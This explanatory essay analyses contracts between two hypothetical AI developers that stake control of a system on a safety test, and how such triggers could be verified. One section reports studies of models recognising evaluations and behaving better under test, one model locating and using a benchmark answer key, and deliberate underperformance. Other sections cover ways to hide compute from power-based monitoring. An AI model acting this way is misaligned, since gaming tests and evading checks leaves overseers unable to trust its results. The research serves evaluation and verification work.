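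In 1982, the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended this reasoning to trade with their no-trade theorem. According to *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014), the theorem implies that private information alone can't lead rational people with a common prior to trade with each other. The bet between Aster and Birch shows why. Each company prefers the bet to an even split only if it expects more than 20 from the bet. In any situation where it was common knowledge that both wanted to sign, both would expect more than 20. Averaged over all such situations using their shared prior, their expected payoffs would add up to more than 40. But the bet always pays out 30 in total, so no such situation can exist.

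One reply is to reject the common prior. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite the economist Stephen Morris's argument that rational people can start with different beliefs, just as they can have different attitudes to risk. This seems especially plausible for AI systems much stronger than today's, since there is no record of similar cases from which both companies could take their starting odds. Another reply is that people don't update as Bayes' rule requires. Brunnermeier and colleagues emphasise overconfidence, which leads people to overreact to their own evidence. Gilboa and colleagues point to the large volume of trade in financial markets as a sign that people hold different beliefs.

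These replies make lasting disagreement believable, but they don't support the bet equally well. If Aster and Birch have different priors, neither has made an obvious mistake. If one of them is overconfident, the deal partly rewards the other for noticing. They would be sensible to exchange evidence first and bet only on any disagreement that remains. If the exchange brings both to 50%, they no longer have a reason to bet, and both would expect to do better with the even split.

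### When both consent for incompatible reasons

Mongin objects even to bets between perfectly rational people, because they may prefer the same option for conflicting reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. In his example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge from a poor country to a fast-growing neighbour. Some inhabitants want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and ideas to end a way of life they consider backward. The others treasure that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect too little traffic to threaten it. Mongin argues that their unanimous support gives the organisation no reason to build.

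The objection is connected to a theorem about combining people's preferences. It assumes that the members of a group, and an observer who judges on their behalf, all satisfy the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, which amount to acting on definite probabilities and values. If the observer must also respect every unanimous preference, then under fairly mild conditions the observer has to copy one member's probabilities or one member's values. Under a stricter unanimity rule, no such observer can exist.

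Critch's machine avoids this result by respecting unanimity and giving up one of Savage's axioms. How much the machine values giving control to Aster depends on how the test turns out, even if neither company cares about the outcome for its own sake. Critch and Russell compare this to a bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The bettors may not care about the year itself, but whoever holds the stakes needs to know it to decide who gets the money.

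Gilboa and colleagues accept many deals between people with different beliefs, and try to exclude only those that depend on the difference. They require that everyone involved prefers the deal by their own odds, and that some single set of odds would make everyone prefer it. For example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will earn $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. Barry agrees to put up the $1 million in return for half of the profit. Agnes thinks success is 90% likely and Barry thinks it is 30% likely, but both would also want the deal if they shared Agnes's odds. By contrast, two people might bet on the price of oil because one thinks the chance of a high price is two thirds and the other thinks it is one third. No single set of odds would make both of them expect to gain.

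The deal between Aster and Birch fails this test when compared with an even split. Each company does better under the deal only if the result in which it wins is more than two thirds likely, and both results can't be that likely under the same odds. The agreement to share the prize after a race passes the test, and so does the trade in which each company mainly wants control in a different state, because both deals are attractive when everyone puts the odds at 50%.

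Brunnermeier and colleagues instead ask whether a deal is inefficient under every reasonable belief, counting as reasonable each party's belief and any average of them. They start with a bet between two economists about whether a pillow contained natural down. Each was 90% sure of being right and staked $100. They would cut the pillow open to settle the bet, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $35, although together they were certain to lose $50. Aster and Birch likewise lose a total of 10 by betting instead of splitting control evenly, whoever is right about the odds.

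The criticism doesn't depend on adding up the two companies' values, which assumes that their units are comparable. By Aster's odds, the bet is worth 27 to Aster and 3 to Birch. A lottery that gave Aster full control 70% of the time, and otherwise split control evenly, would also be worth 27 to Aster, but it would be worth 6 to Birch.

The verdict changes if the alternative to the bet is the earlier race instead of an even split. With a 50% chance of disaster, the race is worth only 7.5 to each company, while the bet is worth 15 to each at shared odds of 50%. In *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues propose a stricter test, which a deal passes only if everyone would prefer it under each party's beliefs. The bet fails this test even against the race, because by Aster's odds it is worth only 3 to Birch.

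| Test | Is the bet better than an even split (20 each)? | Is it better than the race (7.5 each)? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company prefers it by its own odds | Yes | Yes |
| Gilboa and colleagues: both would also prefer it under some shared odds | No | Yes |
| Gayer and colleagues: both would prefer it under Aster's odds and under Birch's | No | No |
| Brunnermeier and colleagues: its total value is higher under every reasonable belief | No | Yes |

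One could answer that beliefs deserve the same respect as tastes. Nobody objects when two people trade apples for bananas because their tastes differ, and on one reading of Savage, probabilities only describe people's choices. Gilboa and colleagues consider this view coherent but unconvincing, because people ask experts for probabilities and criticise each other's odds as unreasonable, which they rarely do with tastes. Aster and Birch could also reply that they don't need an observer's approval. This is a fair defence of a private bet over a pillow, but a weaker one of a bet over a system that could affect everyone else.

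A more practical defence is that the bet may be the only deal both companies would sign. If each is so confident in its own methods that it values building alone at 22, both will reject an even split worth 20 but accept a bet worth 27. Overconfidence can then help produce an agreement that it would otherwise prevent. But mutual consent is a poor argument for the bet, because the companies could also consent to a race. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, describes two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. If Aster and Birch are each 90% sure of winning a race, each also values the race at 27, before counting the risk of disaster. The better argument is that the bet avoids this risk, which is an advantage whichever company has the right odds.

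The problem remains when people give a range of probabilities instead of exact odds. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) considers two politicians choosing between a reform and the status quo, which gives both of them 0. The reform would give Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state, and the reverse in the other. Both regard any probability from 20% to 80% as plausible for the first state. Ann would expect to gain from the reform if that probability were 80%, and Bob would if it were 20%, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good under every plausible probability. Both therefore refuse to endorse the status quo, although the reform gives them an average of −20 in either state. Two developers who say only that the probability of failure is between 10% and 90% could accept a bad bet for the same reason.

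### What the theorem leaves to the negotiators

The theorem describes the Pareto optimal policies but gives no rule for choosing between them, and Critch lists several problems that a real negotiation would have to solve. One is how to satisfy a party with a strong outside option, such as Birch when it expects 28 from building alone. Suppose Aster's starting weight is only 10%. A failed test makes the weights 50:50 and leads to an even split, while a pass gives Birch full control. Birch values this deal at 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, and Aster values it at 0.9 × 20 = 18. Tossing a fair coin between this deal and the original bet would be worth exactly 28 to Birch and 22.5 to Aster.

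No starting weight is enough by itself to make the machine choose that coin toss. At a weight of about 18%, the two deals and every lottery over them score equally, so the companies would have to specify the lottery separately. Critch suggests adjusting the parties' utility functions slightly, so that the edge of the polygon becomes a curve and each point on it has its own weights.

Private information is harder to handle. If Birch has run experiments that Aster hasn't seen, Aster should want the results before it fixes its odds, and might give up some of its weight to get them. Critch doesn't have a procedure for this trade. Each party could state how its beliefs would depend on the other's, and they could then look for a pair of beliefs consistent with both statements, but there might be several such pairs.

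A company can also gain by misreporting its beliefs. One referee of the paper by Desai and colleagues praised the method for removing the incentive to cheat, since it rewards whoever supplies an accurate model (NIPS, 2018), but the example of Aster and Birch shows that this isn't generally true. Suppose the companies fix the starting weights at 50:50, and the machine uses whatever odds they report. Aster still believes that failure is 90% likely but reports 50%, while Birch honestly reports 10%. After a fail, the weights are 83:17 and Aster gets full control. After a pass, they are 36:64, which is close enough for an even split. Aster now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, and Birch's expected value falls to 18.

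Birch has the same temptation. If both report 50%, the weights never move and each gets the even split, worth 20. Each company does better by pretending to be unsure, whether or not the other is honest, but if both pretend, they lose the bet that both wanted. They could avoid this by negotiating directly over who gets control after each result, without reporting their odds to a machine. But each could still exaggerate its outside option to get better terms.

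Another referee doubted that people would insist on a Pareto optimal deal, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours the other side. This objection may matter less for the original bet, which treats the companies symmetrically, but it would be serious for the deal worth 29 to Birch and 18 to Aster.

### What happens as beliefs converge

Adrian and Westerfield study a more ordinary contract, in which an owner hires a manager and the two disagree about how profitable a project will be. When the owner can dictate how hard the manager works, the best contract pays the manager a fixed sum, a share of the project's surplus, and a side bet equal to

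ln(probability the manager gave to what happened ÷ probability the owner gave to it) ÷ (A + a)

where A and a measure how averse the owner and the manager are to risk. The ratio of probabilities is the same one that moves the weights in Critch's theorem. With the odds of Aster and Birch, one failed test makes the ratio 9 and two make it 81. Because of the logarithm, the second failure moves as much money as the first. Greater risk aversion makes the side bet smaller, and if neither party minds risk at all, there is no limit to how much they want to stake. Selling the whole project to the manager also isn't ideal, because it leaves no room for side bets.

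In practice the owner can't observe the manager's effort, so the manager's share of the results has to motivate work as well as settle the bet. Adrian and Westerfield model an owner who learns from the results and a manager who never changes their mind. If the initial disagreement is large, the manager's share starts high and rises over time, while a moderate disagreement leads to a smaller share that falls. A small early shock to beliefs can therefore greatly change how the contract develops. The manager expects the owner to agree eventually, but the effect on pay can last even if that happens.

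Critch's theorem has a starker version of this. Suppose the first test fails, which persuades Birch to adopt Aster's 90% for all later tests. Both companies now give the same probability to every future result, so the weights stay at 90:10. Birch now agrees with Aster about the facts but still has no control. If Birch had changed its mind the day before signing, the weights would have stayed at 50:50 and it would have kept half.

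Adrian and Westerfield's contract makes such changes of mind easier to live with by keeping a running account of what the manager has earned. If the owner pays the balance when the relationship ends, the manager is always indifferent between staying, quitting and being fired. Without that payment, one side would certainly want to end the contract early. Aster and Birch could do the same by settling part of each bet in cash or shares, but no such balance builds up when the only stake is control. Critch and Russell's hope that explicit bets would help negotiations succeed therefore depends on the parties remaining willing to uphold the contract after one of them has lost.

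## Turning an open question into a clause that can be checked

Even if Aster and Birch agree on who gets control after each test result, they may still argue about what the result was. The company that stands to lose control has an incentive to call the test unfair. If the methods have failed, Birch must hand the system to Aster and stop running its own copies, and Aster also needs a way to check that Birch has done both. The contract therefore needs evidence of which outcome has occurred and evidence that each company is doing what that outcome requires.

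### Possible triggers, from easy to hard

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is probably the easiest trigger to write down. The United States once required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The contract would still have to define which operations count. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) distinguishes the operations a chip carries out from those the algorithm strictly needs, and the two can differ, for example when a chip repeats a calculation to save memory. The bigger weakness is that compute is only a proxy for what the companies care about. Better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same compute, so a threshold that looks cautious at signing may soon be too loose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points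 out that even perfect proof that a model stayed under a limit doesn't show that the limit addresses the original worry.

A score on an agreed test is closer to what the companies want to know than a compute figure is, and an arbitrator can read it just as easily. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists several ways such a score can be misleading. The examiners may have tested a different model from the one in use, and the test may not measure what it should. The wording of the test can also change the result. The UK AI Security Institute found that models' scores for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was a question. To fix a trigger, a contract therefore has to specify the test's wording as well as its name.

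It is harder to check whether a safety method works, because that is a claim about everything the system might do. Passing tests can't prove the claim, though one serious failure can disprove it. If a system fails in one use in 10,000, for example, examiners need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and the trials have to resemble real use. Nuclear inspectors had an easier task. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which a treaty banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation from the warheads. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models don't yet have a measurement that all experts would accept as conclusive.

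The companies could see the same evidence and still disagree about whether artificial general intelligence has been achieved, because they may mean different things by the term. They can replace it with something measurable, such as a list of tasks or a level of profit, but then the agreement depends on that measure instead of on artificial general intelligence itself. Progress is also gradual, so even people who share a definition may disagree by a year or more about when a system met it, which matters a great deal if control changes hands on that date.

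Whether an AI system has morally relevant experience, such as the capacity to suffer, is one of the hardest questions to check. Two developers might agree to stop certain kinds of training if it does. Forethought suggests that people could bet on which theory of consciousness will be favored after much more reflection. But there is no agreed test, and what the system says about itself is poor evidence, since its developer can train it to claim or deny almost anything. The trigger therefore has to be something like "the arbiter concludes that the system can suffer" rather than the fact itself, so the agreement depends on the arbiter's judgment.

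Companies can also combine triggers. A compute threshold could require a test, and an ambiguous test result could go to a panel. This reserves the expensive procedure for cases that need it, although a developer that stays under the first threshold avoids all the later steps.

### Who decides

If the trigger is a number, nobody has to make a judgement after signing, so a company that wants a different result has to change its behaviour. Birch could stop a training run just below the threshold and then improve the model in ways the threshold doesn't cover, such as further training or more computation per answer. Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may eventually have to cover these later stages too.

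The developer's own declaration is easy to obtain and well informed, but the developer has an obvious interest in what it says. A brief from the UN (2025) concludes that self-reporting can't replace outside verification. If control passes to Aster once Birch declares a failure, Birch can keep control without lying, by continuing to investigate and never declaring one.

Unlike a formula, an expert panel can weigh evidence that nobody anticipated. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2025 to have a panel check any claim to have reached AGI. The easiest way to influence a panel is to choose its members. If two companies each appoint one loyal expert to a three-member panel, the third member decides alone. Experts who hope to work for a developer may also go easy on it, and even an honest panel can get the answer wrong if it sees only what the developer shows it.

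A court is harder to pack and can order a company to produce documents, but it can act only on what the parties prove. When the evidence is thin, the result may depend on who has to prove what. If Aster has to prove that the methods failed but Birch holds all the logs, Birch can win by not cooperating. If Birch loses, it can appeal and keep running the system in the meantime, unless the contract or a judge prevents it.

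Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can combine information from many people into a price, but they need a separate arbiter to decide whether the event happened before they can pay out. An agreement could use the price itself as a trigger, for example by giving Aster control if the market puts the chance of failure above 50% on an agreed date. But if control is worth billions, a developer may be willing to lose millions on bad trades to push the price across that threshold. Averaging the price over several months would make this more expensive, since other traders could profit by betting against the manipulator.

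Forethought's preferred arbiter for very hard questions is an AI model that both sides roughly trust. The parties would fix the wording of the question and the date in advance, require the model to pass tests of fairness, and let it cancel the deal if it can't reach a conclusion. Forethought acknowledges that the parties would have to bargain over which model and prompt to use. Developers have an additional problem, because one of them may have built the arbiter. Even if the model were neutral, Birch could ask it the question a thousand times before signing, and sign only if it liked the answers. Using a model that doesn't exist yet would prevent this, but the companies would then have to trust whoever trains it.

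### The cost of a wrong verdict

Suppose the verdict is wrong with probability e, whichever state has occurred. Aster gets control if the methods fail and the verdict is right, or if they hold and the verdict is wrong. Aster puts the chance of this at 0.9 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × e, or 0.9 − 0.8e. The bet is therefore worth 30 × (0.9 − 0.8e) to Aster, and the same calculation with the states reversed gives Birch the same value. An error rate of 10% lowers that value from 27 to 24.6. The bet beats an even split, worth 20, only if e is below about 29%.

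A trade across states tolerates much less error than a promise to split control evenly after a race, because that promise gives each company half whoever wins. When each company mainly wants control in a different state and both give each state a 50% chance, the trade is worth 15 − 10e to each, where e is the error rate, compared with about 13.3 for an even split. The trade stops being worthwhile once e reaches about 17%.

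A single expert who is wrong 30% of the time is slightly too unreliable for the bet, which would be worth 19.8. The majority of three such experts is wrong only about 22% of the time if their mistakes are independent, and this raises the bet's value to 21.8. But if two of them always vote for the company that appointed them, the error rate returns to 30%.

Letting the arbiter decline to answer can help even more. Suppose half of all cases are clear, with an error rate of 10%, and in the other half the arbiter does no better than chance. The overall error rate is again 30%. If the arbiter can recognise the unclear cases and the contract splits control evenly in all of them, the deal is worth 0.5 × 24.6 + 0.5 × 20 = 22.3.

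Errors may also favour one side. Suppose sound methods always pass, but Birch can arrange for failed methods to pass with probability b. The bet is then worth 27 × (1 − b) to Aster, which is less than an even split once b is above about 26%. Birch gains little from rigging the test while it still believes in its methods. Its expected value rises only from 27 to 27 + 3b, because it thinks the methods will probably hold anyway. If private experiments convince Birch that the methods will fail, rigging the test could be worth as much as 30. The companies should settle the details of the test before either can try it.

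### When a model or its developer knows about the test

The same bias can arise without any cheating by Birch, if the model behaves better when it seems to be under test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' closed model families, the newest model did best.

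This shows that models can recognise tests when someone asks them to, but not that they do so unprompted or act on it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on both points. Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs that it recognised a test in about 26% of problems in a standard set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of real conversations. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark its questions came from, found the answer key and used it. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found that models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers added it.

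Other results are weaker. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But suspicion didn't always lead to caution. In one episode, a model considered that refusing might be right, guessed that it was probably expected to go ahead, and did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on its answers. The size of the problem seems to vary a lot between models, so Aster and Birch can't assume a standard correction.

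Running the same test more often won't reveal the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models that both score 50% on average across a mixture of settings. One behaves well in every setting that looks like a test and badly in every setting that looks like real use, while the other behaves well half the time in every setting, so the average can't distinguish them. In another example, a contract allows a model to scheme in at most 10% of cases, and the model does so in 5% of tests. If the rate is 20 percentage points higher in real use, the model passes the test but schemes in 25% of real cases, well over the limit.

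One remedy is to give the model the same tasks in both kinds of setting and limit in the contract how much its behavior may differ. Examiners can also rely more on what a model has done than on what it hasn't. If it disables its own monitoring during a test, it can do so, whatever it believed about the test. If it doesn't, that is much weaker evidence that it can't. For Aster and Birch, a "fail" is therefore more trustworthy than a "pass", and Aster should ask for better terms if the test alone decides the outcome.

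Developers can also prepare for tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions when they detected test conditions, and an AI developer could train a model on the questions it expects. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends that both sides be able to inspect the testing equipment while the content of the test stays secret. A developer that would gain from a low score could also train its model to underperform, and better questions alone won't prevent that.

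### Paying for inspections

In 1979, the economist Robert Townsend studied contracts in which one party knows the outcome and the other has to pay to check it, a problem called costly state verification. Suppose an investor lends money to a farmer, and only the farmer sees the harvest. Among the reports that the investor won't check, the farmer will always choose the one with the lowest payment, so the payment has to be the same for all of them. The cheapest arrangement is ordinary debt, in which the farmer owes a fixed repayment and the investor inspects the harvest, through bankruptcy, only when the farmer claims to be unable to pay.

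The same reasoning would help Aster if Birch ran the system and saw first whether the methods worked. Aster can believe a report of failure without checking, because Birch loses control by making one, so Aster needs to inspect only when Birch reports success. The two companies also expect very different inspection costs. Birch thinks it will report success 90% of the time, so if it has to pay for an inspection that costs 10, the bet is worth 18 to Birch, less than an even split. Aster thinks an honest Birch will report success only 10% of the time, so if Aster pays instead, the bet is still worth 26 to Aster.

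Aster could save money by inspecting at random, but only if Birch is penalized when an inspection catches it lying. Suppose the methods have failed but Birch reports success. It gains 30 if nobody inspects and pays a penalty F if someone does. Lying stops being worthwhile when the chance of inspection is above 30 ÷ (30 + F). Without a penalty, Aster has to inspect every time. A penalty of 30 lowers the necessary chance to 50%, and a penalty of 270 lowers it to 10%.

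In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues model this kind of saving with an employer who can pay to inspect a worker's output and who rewards the worker if the inspection goes well. They find that the employer can always do better by promising a larger reward and inspecting less often, so there is no best contract unless something limits the payments. For Aster and Birch, the limit is what Birch can afford to lose, because once a penalty is large enough to bankrupt Birch, increasing it adds no deterrence.

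Inspection can also cost as much as the deal is worth. In another example from Garbuz and colleagues, a worker's effort costs 1 and produces 2, but the employer can detect effort only through an inspection that costs 1. After paying the worker and the inspector, the employer has nothing left. If the two had trusted each other, cooperation would have created a gain of 1.

### Checking that each side keeps its promises

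Suppose the verdict has been reached and Birch has promised to train no successor and to run only the model that passed an agreed test. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that Birch has described its declared work accurately, and that it isn't doing any undeclared work, either in its known data centres or in hidden ones.

It is hard to do this without revealing Birch's code, data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to Aster. Under one proposal, Birch would keep a record of everything its chips do, and inspectors would rerun a random sample of that work in a small computing centre that both companies trust. The centre would report only whether the results matched. If the recorded work accounts for nearly all of the available chip time, too little remains for a large secret training run.

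To estimate what remains, inspectors could put a meter on the power supply, where Birch's software can't alter the readings. But Kimpson and colleagues show that inspectors can learn little from power alone. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the voltage and the numbers themselves, all of which the operator controls. Birch could run its declared work as efficiently as possible and use the saved energy for secret work, and the total would still look like that of a less efficient run with no secret work. The hidden work can also use a faster number format. If the declared work takes half the time and the hidden format is twice as fast, Birch can fit as many hidden operations into the other half as the machine could have done in the whole period using the declared format.

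Kimpson and colleagues calculate from measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips that, in the worst case, a verifier with only a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. They found a way to hide at least 41% in practice. The upper limit falls to 5.9% if the verifier has the most extra access they considered, which includes being able to rerun the declared work under known conditions. If the same percentages held for a data centre that could perform 10^26 operations over the period, a meter alone would be almost useless for enforcing a limit of 10^26. The extra access would reduce the uncertainty to about 6 × 10^24 operations.

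It may be easier to detect what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector built from recordings of one chip's electric current during permitted work, which flags anything different. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, inspectors have to make the initial recordings on the operator's own machine. When hidden training made up 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all of the best-disguised training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment also used one small model on one chip, whereas the largest training runs use many thousands of chips.

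Inspectors could also monitor what enters and leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that computes hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of all the traffic. Inspectors receive only the hashes, but can later demand the original data behind any of them for checking in a secure facility. If Birch misreports one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. The design stops the secret export of results, but not secret work inside the building. Nobody has built the device yet.

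Scher and Thiergart favour slowing the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of, say, 128 could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code. They could also count chips and install cameras right away, and Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

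Security features inside the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence. They can isolate a program even from the chip's owner, and so could show that the model in use is the one that passed the test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that these features need more research before anyone relies on them for this, partly because attackers can extract secrets by measuring power use and timing. Cryptographers can also prove that a computation ran correctly without revealing its contents, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven open problems that keep such proofs from being practical for AI. Kimpson and colleagues add that a "hollow" model that takes little compute to run can pass some existing proofs.

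Most of these tools are still some years away. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computation in data centres cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect determined cheats to be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until research advances substantially. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closest to ready, although these depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies said in a joint statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately (Fortune, 2026). Pilots have begun, and *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's trial of network taps on a rack of chips, as well as a testbed where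 a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from China and several Western countries, still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity.

A joint project is the main exception. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable today, because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses their contributions. If Aster and Birch build their system together, both can have staff on site and neither has to search the other's data centres. If they stay separate, they would do better to promise things they can show, such as payments, board seats or access to a model. A promise by Birch to delete its copy of the weights is close to unverifiable, because Birch can prove that it has wiped a particular machine but not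 that no other copy exists.

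## What the contract cannot foresee, and who decides then

Even if Aster and Birch agree on a good test and a reliable way to check compliance, their contract may not cover their most important decision. The clause that sets who decides unforeseen questions can therefore matter more than all the clauses about the test. Suppose the methods pass and Birch takes control. A few months later, customers start using the system to train their own models, which neither company had considered. If the contract says only that Birch runs the system, Birch decides whether to allow this, however strongly Aster objects.

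### Why contracts have gaps

Some gaps in a contract exist because the future is too unclear for even better lawyers to fill them. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives the example of a contract between IBM and Microsoft in 1980, which ideally would have covered what happened if the internet took off or if Microsoft came to dominate the market for operating systems.

Other gaps exist because precise language is expensive to draft. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, describes a model by economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry in which even a tiny drafting cost makes a vague contract the best choice, however much money is at stake. A contract that grades performance has to distinguish each grade from all the others, so ten grades require 45 distinctions and twenty require 190, but each extra grade improves fewer decisions than the last. The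 cost of proving a breach doesn't favor vagueness in this way, because the parties only have to prove what actually happened. Rinehart suggests that AI could lead to more complete contracts by making them cheaper to draft, but doubts that a system's logs or weights would satisfy a court as evidence.

Companies also leave gaps on purpose, so a gap in the contract doesn't show that nobody thought of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons, such as expecting to know more later or wanting a better-informed judge to fill in the terms. A company may also leave a gap because it has something to hide. If Birch has seen early signs that its model conceals its abilities, proposing a clause about concealed abilities would alert Aster and probably get Birch worse terms.

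### Why ownership matters

In the 1980s, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore began to develop a theory of how ownership matters when contracts are incomplete. An owner has residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't settle. These rights affect behaviour long before anyone uses them. A company that expects its partner to exploit it later will invest less in the partnership now. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

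An example adapted from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the Nobel prize that Hart shared, shows how this works. Suppose Aster can adapt its safety tools to a joint system that runs in one data centre. Working for m months costs Aster m² and makes the system worth 8m. The lawyers can't define a good safety tool precisely enough to price it in advance, so the companies will bargain once the tools exist and evenly split the gains from cooperating. Four months of work is ideal, which costs 16 and makes the system worth 32.

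If Birch owns the data centre, it can lock Aster out and leave it with nothing. But Birch needs the tools as much as Aster needs the data centre, so they split the 8m evenly. Aster receives 4m and does best by stopping work after two months. If Aster owns the data centre, it could earn 4m by using the tools there for something else, so it receives that 4m plus half of the remaining 4m, and works for three months.

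| Arrangement | Months Aster works | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4 | 16 |
| Aster owns the data centre | 3 | 15 |
| Birch owns the data centre | 2 | 12 |

In this model, the companies always reach a deal and use the tools. The loss comes entirely from work that Aster didn't do because it expected to share the proceeds.

If Birch also has valuable work to do, giving Aster the data centre will discourage Birch. Grossman and Hart concluded that ownership should go to the side whose work matters most, counting only work that a contract can't specify. Hart and Moore later found that joint ownership is especially bad if it lets each side lock out the other, because each company would then work as little as if the other owned the data centre. This counts against an even split of control, which otherwise looks like the safest deal for both companies, and against giving the data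 centre to a neutral foundation that could lock out both of them.

Some evidence supports the theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a study in which British manufacturers were more likely to own their suppliers if the manufacturers' own work was technology-intensive, and less likely if the suppliers' work was. The study used technology as a rough measure of how hard work is to specify in a contract. Managers of American filling stations were also more likely to own them if the stations repaired cars, since the quality of repairs is hard to specify. But another theory, about workers who have to divide their attention between tasks, may explain the filling stations equally well.

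The basic model assumes that more work is better, which may be wrong if the work speeds up a dangerous race. A later model by Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny is more useful here because it lets an owner save money by lowering quality. If Birch can drop safety checks alone, it will drop every check that costs it more than it gains from keeping it. If Birch needs Aster's consent and they split the net gain, it will propose only changes that save it more than they cost Aster. Aster might therefore let Birch own the system and insist only on a veto over changes to the safeguards.

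### Control that depends on a signal

In 1992, Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton modelled contracts in which control passes from one party to another when a signal arrives. Hart explains the idea with an entrepreneur who runs a project with an investor's money. The entrepreneur gets personal satisfaction worth $100 from continuing the project, and 10% of the money it makes. Suppose stopping now would save $200. Stopping is better overall, and an investor in control would stop, but an entrepreneur in control would continue, because stopping would bring them only $20 of the savings and lose them the $100 of satisfaction. If stopping would save only $80, continuing is better overall, but the investor would still stop. If a court can verify which situation has occurred, the contract should give the investor control when the savings are large and the entrepreneur control when they are small.

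The same model can show how accurate a safety test has to be before it should determine who controls an AI system. Suppose Birch will always continue development if it has control, and Aster will always stop. Each outcome has the following value to the two companies together:

| Decision | Methods fail | Methods hold |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 4 |
| Continue | 0 | 10 |

Both companies think the methods are as likely to fail as to hold. Permanent control for Birch is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, and permanent control for Aster is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Suppose instead that Aster gets control if a test indicates failure, and Birch gets it otherwise. If the test is correct with probability q, the expected value is 10q when the methods fail and 10q + 4(1 − q) = 6q + 4 when they hold. The average is 8q + 2.

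Using the test is better than leaving Aster in charge only if q, the probability that the test is right, is above 62.5%. A test that is right 90% of the time raises the joint value to 9.2, but a coin toss lowers it to 6. So if the more cautious company has control, having no test is better than using a bad one.

A missed failure means a loss of 10, and a false alarm a loss of 6. If the test catches a share s of failures and wrongly rejects a share f of sound methods, the joint value is 5 + 5s − 3f. A test that never raises a false alarm has to catch more than 40% of failures to be worth using. If models behave better during tests than outside them, s could easily fall below 40%.

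The test also has to be more accurate if the companies are already fairly sure of the answer. If both think failure is 90% likely, permanent control for Aster is worth 9.4, and the test has to be right about 94% of the time to do better. If both think failure is 10% likely, permanent control for Birch is worth 9, and the test has to be right about 84% of the time. Passing control on a signal is most useful when the companies are unsure.

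These calculations all assume that the companies can't bargain after one of them has taken control. If they could bargain freely and at no cost, they would always make the better decision, whoever had control. For example, if the methods failed while Birch had control, Aster could pay Birch to stop, since stopping adds 10 to the joint value. Every arrangement would then be worth 10, and control would affect only who paid whom. If bargaining succeeded half the time, a test would still have to be right more than 62.5% of the time to be worth using, but it would add only half as much value.

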